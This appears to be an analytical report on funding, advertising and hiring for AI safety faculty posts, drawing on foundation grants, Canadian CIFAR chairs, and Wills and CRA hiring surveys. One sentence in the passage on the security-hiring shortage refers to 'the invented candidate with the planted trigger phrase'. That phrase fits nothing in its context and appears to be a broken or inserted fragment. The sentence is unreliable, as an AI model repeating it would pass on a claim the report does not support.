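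The University of Texas at Austin has received two such grants. The first, from December 2024, was $885,000 over two years for AI safety research and field-building, which means drawing more people into the subject. The philosopher Christian Tarsney and the computer scientist Brad Knox lead the work, according to *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's database, which reproduces the foundation's grant descriptions. In May 2025 the foundation recommended $1.65 million over three years for Scott Aaronson, a professor at the university, to study questions that involve both AI safety and computational complexity theory, according to Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety*. While both grants run, they provide about $990,000 a year, nearly enough for five professors at $200,000 each, but neither requires the university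 to hire a professor.

Some of the foundation's smaller grants encourage academics to move into AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins University — Course Buyouts* describes a $94,600 grant from April 2025 that pays the university to release Anqi Liu from teaching so that she can explore and prepare for AI safety work. The grant also pays for a retreat with her doctoral students. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over four years for course development, teaching and research at Princeton University by two of Elad Hazan's graduate students, to help them explore a move from optimisation algorithms to alignment.

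If Liu moves into safety, the foundation will have helped produce a safety professor for about 2% of the $4.1 million that our imaginary chair would cost. She may decide against it, or return to her old subject when the money runs out. Even if only one in ten succeeded, buyouts would be much cheaper than chairs, although a department gains no additional teacher or supervisor when a member changes topic.

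The foundation has also funded larger groups of existing researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* reports almost $14.5 million in April 2022 for projects by researchers such as David Bau at Northeastern University and Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia University. In December 2025, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it awarded Pascal Poupart of the University of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton University $412,500 over two years for work on safer AI agents, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

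Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, funds researchers in much the same way. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* (2026) describes a March 2026 seminar that presented Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving to faculty as an introduction to grants for AI research. Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme aims to help AI benefit humanity by 2050, so it covers much more than safety. The latest cohort it describes has 21 early-career and seven senior fellows, which brought the total to 99 fellows at 42 institutions. Schmidt Futures reported that early-career fellows in the 2024 cohort could receive up to $300,000 over two years and had to be postdocs or professors without tenure. For a new assistant professor, the award works rather like a second start-up package, but a university must already have hired her.

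The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, runs fellowships and offers professors money for graduate students and postdocs who study "AI existential safety", or risks from AI to humanity's survival. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes five years of support for doctoral students, covering tuition, fees, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year and $10,000 for research expenses. For the postdoctoral fellowship, a mentor at the host institution, typically a professor, must promise in writing to support the applicant's safety research, according to Harvard University's *Future of Life Institute*. A university where no mentor will make that promise can't host a fellow, so a shortage of safety professors limits where the fellowship can be used.

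None of these foundations' programmes pays a university to create a professorship. There may be exceptions among their grants, since Longterm Wiki lists more than 2,600 by Coefficient Giving alone. A foundation could afford to fund a professorship. At $200,000 a year, an assistant professor's salary and benefits would cost $1.2 million over the first six years, and a $300,000 start-up package would bring the total to $1.5 million, the same as Liang's grant. The university would then have to take over the salary if the professor earned tenure.

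However, a foundation that paid for such a faculty line would lose most of its control. The department would choose the professor and later decide on tenure, and the professor could change subject the following year. Liang's grant, by contrast, went to somebody whose work the foundation already knew. Creating a faculty line also takes a year or more of committee work, while a grant can start within months.

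Staff shortages at foundations might still favour chairs. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few advisers can find and check suitable projects. Coefficient Giving has a reason to stress this shortage, since it is trying to recruit grantmakers. If the claim is even roughly right, a $10 million chair has an advantage over twenty $500,000 grants, because the foundation would have to assess only one proposal and the university would do the rest of the vetting through its own search.

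### Government chairs and fellowships

Governments pay for posts more often than foundations do, usually for a fixed term. Canada's main programme of this kind for AI is the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) has run since 2017. Chairholders work at universities and belong to one of three national AI institutes. In May 2026 CIFAR appointed 22 new chairs and renewed 20, bringing the total to 143, according to *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026). The C$24 million comes to about C$571,000 for each of these 42 chairs, or C$114,000 a year over five years.

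This funding helps with a professor's salary and laboratory but wouldn't normally cover both. Holders value the freedom it gives them. In *Advancing AI research in Canada* (Brooks, 2025), the roboticist Liam Paull says the money is unrestricted and has let his students explore a wide range of ideas. Early in his career, Gauthier Gidel used it to pay a postdoc, and David Rolnick has used it to support students in risky areas that are harder to fund.

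All 143 chairholders have the same title, so none of the chairs carries a safety label. Several holders do work on safety. David Duvenaud, a safety researcher at the University of Toronto, had his chair renewed in 2026, and David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the Université de Montréal, received one in 2025. Zhijing Jin, the other new chair in 2025, plans to use simulations of many interacting AI agents to inform safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, has also held a chair. The programme doesn't favour safety over other kinds of AI research. The round that renewed Duvenaud's chair also renewed Jeff Clune's, and Clune recently co-founded a company that is trying to build self-improving AI.

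These chairs are easy to miss in a count of safety posts because they aren't labelled as such. A count of safety researchers with outside funding can instead be too high, because one person may hold several awards. Hadfield has a Bloomberg professorship at Johns Hopkins, and Schmidt Sciences' *Gillian Hadfield* also lists a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and a senior AI2050 fellowship. Adding up the three programmes would count her three times.

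The May 2026 round of Canadian chairs used up the last of the C$162.2 million that CIFAR administers for them, and its five-year terms run to 2031, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*. CIFAR and the three institutes had asked for another C$186 million to extend the programme to 2036. The government didn't immediately agree, but promised a broader update of its AI strategy. All existing chairs had funding until at least March 2027.

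Canada has also started a programme to recruit researchers in any field from abroad. University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy* reports C$504 million over eight years for the first 64 Eddie Goldenberg Research Chairs. Sixty will receive C$500,000 or C$1 million a year, and four will receive C$1.5 million. The smallest award is more than four times the average CIFAR chair. Five of the 64 titles include AI, among them "AI for Nature" and a chair in AI-enabled electron microscopy, but none concerns AI safety. The chairs cover subjects the government considered critical for Canada's future, from wildfire resilience to maternal health. The first holders start in July 2027, and another 36 chairs will follow.

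Canadian funding designated for AI safety goes to projects rather than chairs. CIFAR runs a research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, with funding for applied research and for work that investigators propose themselves. The British government also funds projects. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and has since announced its first 60 grants, with total support of £27 million for alignment research. If those 60 projects received all of it, they would get an average of £450,000 each, similar in size to the Texas and Waterloo grants. Britain funds individual academics too. Wooldridge won a Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowship from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, in addition to his Ashall Professorship.

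The CRA Trustworthy AI Research Fellowship, which Microsoft supports, offers a $16,500 stipend, according to the Computing Research Association's *Computing Research News* (2025). It does not provide a faculty post, though it may help a postdoc prepare for one in trustworthy AI. Applicants must already hold a faculty or visiting research position (a postdoc counts) at an American university, have finished a doctorate in computing one to three years earlier, and have training or substantial research experience in a social science. The first fellows were to attend a four-day field school in August 2025 and then meet online every quarter.

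### Whether outside money adds professors

When a department hires a professor of AI safety from its regular budget, it has one fewer post for fields such as databases or graphics. A donor can remove much of this conflict by paying for an additional post. The database researchers then lose little by agreeing to the hire, and they gain a colleague who can teach machine learning.

The early Canadian chairs offer some support for this. Of the first 46 holders, 24 had moved to Canada and were taking up their first faculty positions, according to CIFAR (2019). Some of their universities would surely have hired them anyway, though nobody knows how many. The posts were also in AI, where computer science departments already wanted to hire in 2019. Posts in safety would be a better test, because departments rarely ask for them. But Hadfield's chair is the only endowed post described here that could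 serve as one, and Johns Hopkins was already planning to hire in AI policy.

Endowments are also useful when a university's ordinary budget shrinks, because a dean has less reason to cancel the search for a chair that has its own fund. In a March 2025 survey by the Computing Research Association, 23% of the department leaders who had launched searches reported a full or partial hiring freeze. But donors can also give less. Gifts to the endowments in the NACUBO survey fell by 9.2% in the same financial year, and by 26% at the smallest institutions.

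Whether a chair adds a professor depends on what the university does with the salary it saves. Suppose a $5 million gift yields $245,000 a year and the university gives the chair to somebody it already pays $200,000. If the payout covers her salary, the dean can use the $200,000 to hire another computer scientist, cover a deficit or lend it to the law school. A donor who wants one more safety professor would have to insist on a new faculty position, in writing, and ask what happens to it when the first holder leaves. The Oxford and Washington gifts rewarded distinguished people, which is a good use of money, but they aren't evidence that donors increase the number of posts.

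Critics of donor-funded posts worry that a donor could decide which subjects a university studies, or make professors reluctant to publish findings that the donor dislikes. The grants above clearly influence which subjects are studied. The stated purpose of the Princeton grant, for example, is to help two students explore a move from optimisation into alignment. Government agencies also steer research when they choose their priorities. But if a few advisers do direct most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, the whole field could miss what they overlook.

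A donor's influence over findings is a greater concern when the donor sells AI. Google paid for half of the Hinton Chair, Microsoft supports the CRA fellowship, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of the Alignment Project. None of these arrangements has shown signs of interference so far. An endowed chair should protect a professor better than the grants that make up most safety funding, because the company has already handed over the money, whereas the holder of a three-year grant and her students have to think about renewal.

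The other common objection is that the post ends when the funding does. This is less serious for professors than for the people they employ. If Canada lets the CIFAR chairs lapse, a holder with tenure keeps her job but loses the money for two or three students. A postdoc on a grant, such as the one at King's College London whose job ends in October 2027, becomes unemployed or has to move when the funding ends.

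Long-running temporary funding can lead to permanent posts. *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI*, an early announcement of a research centre led from Cambridge, promised ten years of funding and about ten postdoc positions, with research due to begin in April 2017. The founders hoped to add longer-term funding later and to make the subject one where talented people could expect "lasting careers". The centre is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, the partner in the university's assistant professorship in responsible machine learning. That is one permanent post after most of a decade. Its subject is broader than safety, and the university might have created it without the centre.

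A university can also promise the permanent post at the start, as York did with its first lectureship in AI safety. A foundation could fund the appointee's first three years as a research fellow, and the university would pay for the post after that. This would cost the foundation about as much as the grants that foundations already make, and the department would have to decide before receiving the money whether it wanted a permanent safety researcher.

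## What happens between the advertisement and the appointment

A university can fund and advertise a position in AI safety and still not appoint a safety researcher. It may cancel the search, its chosen candidates may turn it down, or the committee may prefer someone from another research area on its list. Computing departments, most of them American, fill about three-quarters of the tenure-track positions they try to fill. There seems to be no separate figure for positions designated for AI safety, and it is hard to find out who got them.

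### How many searches end in a hire

Wills warns that his counts of advertisements cover searches rather than hires. He has also asked departments how their searches turned out. *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2017* reports answers from 155 institutions. Wills repeated the survey in *2018 Computer Science Tenure-Track Faculty Hiring Outcomes*, and again for 2019 and 2022.

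*Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2019* (Wills, 2019) is based on a survey that Wills emailed in September 2019 to 460 institutions that had advertised between August and December 2018. He asked how many tenured or tenure-track professors each had sought, how many it had hired, which of his 16 areas the new hires worked in, and what jobs they had held before. He received usable answers from 147 institutions (32%). Leading departments and undergraduate colleges replied somewhat more often than the rest, but the mix of respondents was close to that of all advertisers. Departments that had failed to hire may still have been less inclined to respond.

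For 2022, Wills had answers from 148 institutions, 37% of the 400 he had counted in advertisements the previous autumn. He probably invited more than 400, because in the 2019 round he kept collecting advertisements until the end of December. The response rate may therefore have been closer to a third.

| Hiring year | Institutions that replied | Positions sought | Positions filled | Institutions that hired nobody |
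|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 323 | 241 (75%) | 18% |
| 2018 | 176 | 363 | 269 (74%) | 22% |
| 2019 | 147 | 355 | 267 (75%) | 13% |
| 2022 | 148 | 379 | 289 (76%) | 21% |

The share of positions filled barely changed, but departments seeking more people were much less likely to hire nobody. In the 2019 survey, 24% of the institutions seeking one professor hired none, compared with 13% of those seeking two. All 50 institutions seeking three or more hired at least one.

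The 24% figure looks like the relevant one for posts with safety in the title, since these are often single openings, as at York and Warwick, but it may be too pessimistic for research universities. Forty of the 59 institutions seeking one person were undergraduate colleges, which have more trouble hiring. Only 11 PhD-granting institutions sought one person, and at most two of them failed to hire, but 11 cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

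Some departments hire more people than they advertised for. In the 2019 survey, the institutions whose advertisements gave a number advertised 183 positions but told Wills they had been seeking 237. A committee with two good finalists can sometimes get a second position from the dean, which could go to a safety researcher who came second.

There seems to be no later survey of this kind. A list of Wills's publications, as of November 2025, includes nothing on outcomes after 2022. The hires in his last survey therefore came before nearly all the designated searches described so far.

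### Why positions stay empty

The Taulbee Survey, which covers mainly PhD-granting departments, has more recent figures. According to CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, departments filled 303 of the 388 assistant professorships they tried to fill in 2025 (78%), 26 of 46 associate professorships (57%), and 31 of 43 full professorships (72%). Overall, they filled 360 of 477 tenure-track and tenured positions (75%), almost exactly the rate Wills found in earlier years.

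The two senior ranks together make up 57 of 89, or 64%. Old Dominion's search for a cluster leader and Binghamton's for a professor of trustworthy AI were both at senior ranks, where candidates usually have secure jobs already and can turn down an offer without much risk.

CRA also asked why positions had stayed empty, and received 98 answers covering all roles, including teaching and research jobs:

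- 45 said candidates had turned down their offers
- 21 had not found anyone who met their hiring goals
- 15 were still trying to hire
- 10 gave other reasons
- 7 had a vacancy that they weren't filling for administrative reasons

CRA calls the 98 both "departments" and "responses," but its table gives a total of 74 departments, so some departments probably gave more than one reason.

Departments thus reported refusals about twice as often as a lack of suitable candidates. The balance may well be different in a designated search. One refusal is more likely to end a search when the title is narrow. A department recruiting across computer science can make an offer to a cryptographer if its first choice, a roboticist, goes elsewhere. A department with a post in AI safety needs a second safety researcher, and York's department needs one who also knows safety analysis.

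In comments on the 2019 survey by Wills, departments mentioned competition from industry, too few qualified applicants, and salaries. To attract a new professor, some would have had to pay more than their existing professors earned.

A successful search doesn't always increase the total number of AI safety professors. When a university recruits a safety specialist from another university, the total rises only if the second university replaces them with another safety specialist. Of the 218 new assistant professors whose previous job CRA recorded in 2025, 74 (34%) came from another university, while 82 (38%) had recently been postdocs. Moves to other academic posts made up 38% of reported departures, almost the same share as retirements (39%).

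### Cancelled and frozen searches

A university can cancel an approved and advertised position after people have applied. In spring 2025, Brown University cancelled searches that were under way in five departments, including classics and urban studies, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Department chairs brace for ripple effects from faculty hiring freeze* (2025). None of the five was in computing. Brown had a $46 million budget deficit, faced threats to its federal funding, and had already limited faculty growth to 1%.

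The Computing Research Association surveyed its member departments from 14 to 20 March 2025 to find out how far hiring freezes had spread in computing. It contacted 243 departments and schools, and 134 leaders at 126 institutions responded (55%). Ninety per cent of respondents had launched a faculty search that year, with an average of 3.23 open tenured or tenure-track positions. Of those who had launched a search, 23%, at 28 institutions, reported a full or partial hiring freeze.

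Some searches continued despite a freeze, but 19 institutions reported pausing some or all of their positions. The pauses affected about 50 tenured or tenure-track positions (15% of those open at the responding institutions) and about 20 teaching positions. That is about 2.6 tenured or tenure-track positions per institution, not far below the average number of openings, so a department that had to pause probably lost most of its hiring for the year.

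Leaders whose searches were in trouble may have been more willing to answer, which would make 15% too high for computing as a whole. But several state systems and universities announced freezes after the survey closed, and CRA expected a later survey would have found more. Some departments also held back without a formal decision; one leader described "just vibes coming down from campus leadership that we should pull back".

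Several leaders told the Computing Research Association that they intended to finish their searches but might not be able to make further offers if their first candidates said no. This matters because refusals are the most common reason for unfilled positions in the Taulbee figures. A department can ordinarily make an offer to its next candidate if its first choice declines in April, but in spring 2025 some departments had only one attempt. Departments with narrow titles would have had the most difficulty choosing someone certain to accept.

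The freezes barely show in the Taulbee results. Departments filled 75% of positions in 2025, about the same as in 2022, and gave administrative reasons in only seven of the 98 answers. The most likely explanation is that departments did not count a search as an attempt to hire if the university stopped it early. If so, the fill rate leaves out those searches, and a position advertised in October is less likely to be filled than the rate suggests.

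Plans and advertisements for the 2026 season are available, but comparable figures on hires are not yet. CRA does not seem to have repeated its survey on freezes. In the most recent Taulbee Survey, open from October 2025 to February 2026, the departments that answered had 1,475 assistant professors and expected 1,645 a year later, an increase of 170. This looks optimistic. Departments hired about 300 assistant professors in 2025, but the number in post still fell, partly no doubt because some were promoted or left. The 588 advertised positions that Academic Jobs counted for 2026 also suggest that the forecast is too high, although that count covers small colleges as well as research departments.

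In a survey that the American Council on Education published in January, 98% of senior university leaders said federal policy had created at least some uncertainty, and nearly three-quarters called it moderate or extreme (ACE, 2026). The question was about institutional planning in general, so it shows only that the conditions behind the 2025 freezes persisted.

### Hired, but in another area

Departments often appoint someone from a different area than the one they advertised. Wills compared the areas departments advertised with the areas of the people they hired.

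| Area | Advertised, 2019 | Hired, 2019 | Advertised, 2022 | Hired, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, data mining and machine learning | About 18% | 26% | Less than 26% | 26% |
| Security | 18% | 16% | 19% | 15% |
| Data science | 15% | 6% | About 16% | 6% |
| AI, data science and databases combined | 35% | 33% | 32% | 35% |

AI gained and data science lost between advertisement and hire, but much of that shift is probably due to labeling. A department might advertise a position in data analytics, which Wills counts as data science, and then report the person it hired under AI. When he combined AI, data science and databases into one category, most of the difference disappeared.

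The gap in security is harder to explain away. Security accounted for 19% of the positions sought in 2022 but only 6% of new doctorates, so departments were competing for a small group of people. This shortage could help some safety researchers, because most of the designated advertisements examined earlier list AI security, and a committee that can't find a conventional security specialist may be more open to the invented candidate with the planted trigger phrase. The shortage would help alignment theorists much less.

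Wills gives two other reasons for the differences. Advertisements that named no area accounted for 30% of the positions at the responding institutions, and those departments may have wanted a different mix. Some committees couldn't find anyone suitable in the areas they had listed, or found better candidates in other areas.

These comparisons use totals, so they miss many changes of area that cancel out between departments. If one department advertises in AI and hires a security researcher while another does the opposite, the totals still match. The true share of positions that changed area must therefore be larger than the table implies. The 16 areas also don't separate safety from the rest of AI, so the surveys can't show how often a position that named safety went to a safety researcher.

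Suppose 20 advertisements name safety in one season, five in the job title and 15 in lists of five topics each. If departments fill three-quarters of the positions in each group, they hire about four people for the first group and 11 for the second. If each listed topic is equally likely to be the new hire's field, about two of those 11 people work on safety. The 20 advertisements would then produce about six safety professors. The real number could be higher if safety candidates are unusually strong, or lower if departments list the topic mainly to attract applications.

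### The same job, advertised again

A job may be advertised twice for reasons other than a failed first search. Old Dominion's repeated notices for a cluster leader may reflect two senior positions, or a first appointee who accepted and then withdrew. The December 2025 notice probably just extended the search that opened in September.

It is less clear whether York's second notice for a Lecturer in AI Safety advertised a new post or the first one again. The notice dropped the initial research fellowship and the three research priorities, which suggests a new post with different funding. But the department might have failed to fill the first post and removed those conditions to attract more applicants.

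If York filled the first post, it now has two faculty positions in AI safety. If it didn't, it has one position that it advertised twice, and anyone who adds up advertisements over two years will count that position twice.

### Who was appointed

Of the five designated searches or programmes followed here, only the one at Johns Hopkins can be traced to a named appointee. Gillian Hadfield, who holds the chair in AI alignment and governance, came from the University of Toronto. Part of her work treats alignment as a problem of incomplete contracts, because a designer can't specify everything an AI system should do, much as the parties to a contract can't foresee every dispute. Her background in law and economics is quite far from the security research that most designated advertisements describe.

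Hadfield's appointment may not have come from an advertisement. The "AI and Society" chairs that Johns Hopkins advertised in 2022 would have suited her, but a university can also approach a senior scholar directly. The computer science department's 22 tenure-track AI hires in one year must have come from many searches, and the total isn't broken down by cluster. Some of the 22 may work on the safety of autonomous systems and others on medical imaging.

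Old Dominion's total, also 22, isn't divided by cluster either. The Trustworthy AI posts in computer science and criminology were due to start in fall 2025, so anyone hired for them has been teaching for a year. No public announcement seems to name anyone hired for either post or for the leader's post.

The advertised posts at Stony Brook and the University of Texas at Arlington were to start this autumn, but it isn't yet clear who was appointed. New professors often appear on department websites weeks or months after they arrive. There is also no clear public record of who, if anyone, became York's first Lecturer in AI Safety, and a person chosen through the June 2026 advertisement may not have started yet.

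Universities usually announce a new professor with a photograph, a previous job and a few research interests, but leave out the position number. If a school hires five people in AI in one year, an outsider can't tell which of them filled the trustworthy AI position. A search may therefore have succeeded even if no hire can be traced to it.

Using research interests to guess who filled a designated position would make these positions seem to go to safety researchers every time, because the method would count only safety researchers as hires. Stony Brook's advertisement, for example, was open to all areas of AI, so its committee could have hired a specialist in AI for science. Anyone who searched the department's website for a new professor of trustworthy AI would miss that person and might instead pick someone hired through another search.

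A sounder method would start with everyone who joined the department. A researcher could compare the department's archived faculty lists from before and after the advertised starting date, read each new professor's recent papers, and then ask the search chair which of them filled the designated position. This would involve writing to Daniel Takabi, who handled questions about the leader's post, for Old Dominion, and asking three colleges at Arlington.

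## Where safety-focused researchers find academic jobs

Counts of designated positions leave out the safety researchers whom departments hire through open or broadly worded searches. Finding them requires starting with the researchers and tracing where they get jobs. The evidence suggests that many people interested in safety build their records in robustness, language processing or another established field, but it's too thin to show whether safety work helps or harms a candidate.

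### Most new AI doctorates go to companies

About 32% of people who completed AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 went into academia and 63% into industry, according to a chart of Taulbee Survey data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The report's text puts industry's share at 65% because it excludes roughly 17 people who were self-employed, out of work or in some other situation. That share is down from a peak of 77% in 2022, which also excludes these groups.

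| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Of the 80 additional AI doctoral graduates since 2022, 66 went to academia, six to government and eight to industry, which hired about as many as before. Stanford HAI slightly overstates academia's share by attributing all the growth to it.

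That shift may already have reversed. The share of new computing PhDs going into academia fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025, while the share going into industry rose from 54.8% to 61.4%, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. These figures come from 63 American departments and schools that reported every year. They cover all of computing, so the trend in AI may differ.

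The data also have gaps. American departments didn't know what 578 of their 2,093 new doctoral graduates were doing in 2025. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the survey's average response rate among American institutions at 73%.

The bigger problem for aspiring professors is that the published totals for "academia" include postdocs without counting them separately. Postdocs must account for a large part of those totals. According to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Demographics*, the departments surveyed employed 532 postdocs and 1,563 assistant professors in 2025. If a postdoc lasts two years, these departments fill about 266 postdoc positions a year, nearly as many as the 303 assistant professorships they filled in 2025.

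Hiring data give a rough upper limit on how many people go straight from a doctorate to an assistant professorship. Of the new assistant professors in 2025 whose previous job was known, 62 (28%) came from neither another university nor a recent postdoc. Applied to all 303 hires, 28% gives about 86 people, some of whom presumably came from companies. Even if all 86 were new graduates, they would be only 17% of the 509 new doctorates who entered academia that year, and about 5% of all those with a known destination. These figures exclude professorships at undergraduate colleges, abroad or outside computing, which would add to the total. So most of the 32% of AI doctorates who go into academia still have to go on the faculty job market.

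### Following a group from the start

A list of professors who work on AI safety includes only people who got faculty jobs. Estimating a candidate's chances requires a group chosen in advance, including those who later joined companies or left research. Recipients of doctoral fellowships come closest, because funders select them years before they look for jobs.

Open Philanthropy profiled 41 AI fellows in five classes between 2018 and 2022. It announced four fellows in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) but profiled five. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 17 fellows in classes from 2022 to 2026. Five of the 17 also appear in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022), because the two funders split the cost of supporting them. The programmes therefore chose 53 doctoral students between them. The Future of Life Institute also lists four postdoctoral fellows,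 for a total of 57.

There seems to be no published count of how many of these 57 people now hold faculty posts, work at AI companies or are still training. Open Philanthropy's profiles date from the time of the award. The Future of Life Institute mostly gives only a university and a class year. It lists only one of its 17 doctoral fellows as a professor, Zhijing Jin of the 2022 class, who is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto.

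A second professor is Chris Maddison, who was a doctoral student at Oxford when he joined the 2018 class. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020) lists him and David Duvenaud as the supervisors of Dami Choi, a fellow at the University of Toronto. At least two of the 53 can therefore supervise doctoral students. The true number is almost certainly higher, since this evidence misses anyone who became a professor but did not supervise a later fellow.

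Fifty-three is also too large a denominator, because many of the fellows haven't had time to finish their doctorates. Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Cynthia Chen were about to start theirs in 2022, and fellows from later classes may well be students for years. The 30 people in the classes of 2018 to 2021 are a better denominator. If they had followed the 2024 pattern for AI doctorates, about 19 would have gone to industry and nine or ten to academia, including postdocs.

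A researcher could complete the count in a few days by looking up each of the 30 on personal and university websites and recording the person's current job, its start date and whether it is permanent. New York University's Center for Data Science already publishes a similar list, *Faculty Fellow Alumni Outcomes*, which names the next position of each of its former fellows. Some went to Meta and others to universities, including Umang Bhatt, who became an assistant professor and fellow in computer science at Cambridge.

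Tracing researchers into academic jobs has to start from an old list. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's page listed Yawen Duan in the class of 2023 at Cambridge, while the current version lists him in the class of 2026 at Oxford. He may have deferred or moved, but anyone relying on the current page would have the wrong starting date for him. An announcement from the time, such as the Future of Life Institute's *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (2022), is safer.

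### Why fellows are unusual candidates

Even a complete count would cover only an exceptional group. Open Philanthropy accepted fewer than 3% of more than 1,130 applications when it chose its first 30 fellows, and academic excellence was one of its criteria. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), the first class included Noam Brown, who had built the first AI system to beat top humans at no-limit poker. Brown and Maddison had each won a best paper award at a leading machine learning conference, as had Lydia Liu and Max Simchowitz in the next class, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019). Of the 41 fellows in all five classes, 27 were at Berkeley, Stanford or MIT.

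If half of Open Philanthropy's fellows became professors, that would be weak evidence of demand for safety research, because most departments would want to interview them whatever they worked on. The fair comparison is with equally accomplished students who had no interest in safety. Open Philanthropy could also provide a useful comparison with the applicants it nearly chose, but this would show how the fellowship affected careers, not whether the research topic did.

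Most newcomers to safety research take a shorter route. MATS (2026), a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors, takes about 120 people per cohort and had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. One cohort is more than twice the size of all the doctoral classes above combined. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a LessWrong post based on more than 600 profiles from MATS and eight other safety and governance programmes, reports that 21.5% of the fellows had done another fellowship before or after.

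These programmes produce many researchers, but they don't award doctorates, and the faculty posts examined earlier nearly always require one or its equivalent. A MATS fellow without a doctorate would need about five more years of study before she could apply. So the AI safety field can grow quickly without adding many faculty candidates until the 2030s.

### What the fellows said they worked on

Open Philanthropy's profiles also show how young researchers presented themselves to a funder that wanted to hear about the risks of AI. If fellows avoided the word "safety" even there, they would probably avoid it in a faculty application too.

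The table sorts the 41 profiles by their wording. The safety column contains profiles that mention safety, or the alignment of AI with human values, preferences or intentions. The next column contains the remaining profiles that mention robustness, reliability, interpretability, explanation or fairness.

| Class | Fellows | Safety or alignment | Robustness, interpretability or fairness | None of these |
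|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2020 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2021 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 12 | 15 | 14 |

Five of the first 30 profiles mention safety or alignment, compared with seven of the 11 in 2022. Much of the increase comes from a second funder, the Future of Life Institute. All five fellows it co-funded are in the safety category, as are two of the other six. Some cases are borderline. Qian Huang, for example, counts under interpretability because she wanted to align machine reasoning with human reasoning, which isn't quite alignment in the usual sense.

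Researchers outside the safety column often worked on subjects that departments already recognise. Aditi Raghunathan aimed to make machine learning systems provably reliable and fair, especially under attack. Peter Henderson worked on robust decision-making in language systems, better evaluation methods, and machine learning in law and government. Their records would suit an ordinary search in machine learning or language processing, as well as several of the advertisements for trustworthy AI.

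Some of the 14 profiles in the last column describe alignment research without using the word "alignment", so a search for that word would miss them. Leqi Liu was developing systems that infer what people want from how they behave. Tan Zhi-Xuan was asking how a machine could work out human goals and values when human reasoning is limited. Ethan Perez wanted algorithms that could eventually answer questions people can't, which raises the problem of how anyone would check the answers.

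Descriptions of Usman Anwar's work varied with the occasion. In its 2022 newsletter, the Future of Life Institute listed his topics as inverse constrained reinforcement learning (inferring from people's behaviour which limits they observe), impact regularizers (penalties that discourage a system from causing large side effects) and generalization. In the same year, Open Philanthropy described his goal as useful, versatile and "human-aligned" AI systems. A machine learning professor would probably find the first description easier to judge.

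### From alignment to a faculty post

Zhijing Jin's profile uses terms from both language processing and AI safety in one sentence about her research. She used causal inference to make language models more robust and easier to explain, which she linked to "inner alignment", or making sure a trained system pursues the right objective. She also tried to make models agree with human values, which she linked to "outer alignment", or giving a system the right objective in the first place. A hiring committee in language processing could understand this work without knowing either alignment term.

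Her publications fit that reading. Of the 11 papers that the Future of Life Institute lists for her and her laboratory, eight appeared at conferences on language processing or language models, or at workshops attached to them. Two more were at NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference. The papers cover topics clearly relevant to safety, such as how models respond to harmful requests, how further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and whether groups of AI agents cooperate or use up a shared resource. But computer science departments already know how to rank the conferences.

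Jin became an assistant professor within about three years of the fellowship and received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2025. Her title doesn't include the word "safety", but it isn't clear whether Toronto hired her through an open search or one for a specific research area.

David Krueger's career is harder to explain by conference rankings alone. By 2022 he was supervising two of Open Philanthropy's fellows at Cambridge, Anwar and Lauro Langosco. Langosco's main interest was AI alignment, which his profile defines as building generally intelligent systems that do what their operator wants. The profile also lists an interest in how deep learning systems generalise, so the group's interests included mainstream machine learning. Krueger has since moved to the Université de Montréal, so a researcher whose students openly work on alignment has held posts at two leading universities.

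Maddison's fellowship came from a programme on the risks of advanced AI, but his research as a student was on inference and optimisation. His appointment is therefore weak evidence that safety researchers find academic jobs. A count of the fellows' careers should record what each new professor publishes separately from who funded their doctorate.

Professors like these also add to the supply of safety researchers. Maddison was helping to train another fellow within two years of his own award, and Krueger's two students were both in the class two classes after Choi's. A department that hires one safety researcher may eventually train several candidates for other departments, provided they don't all take jobs at companies.

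### The pull of companies

These researchers often have ties to AI companies before they graduate. Nine of the 41 Open Philanthropy profiles mention time at a laboratory such as Google Brain, Facebook AI Research, DeepMind or OpenAI. Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind while still a student at Oxford, and one of Perez's two supervisors worked at Facebook.

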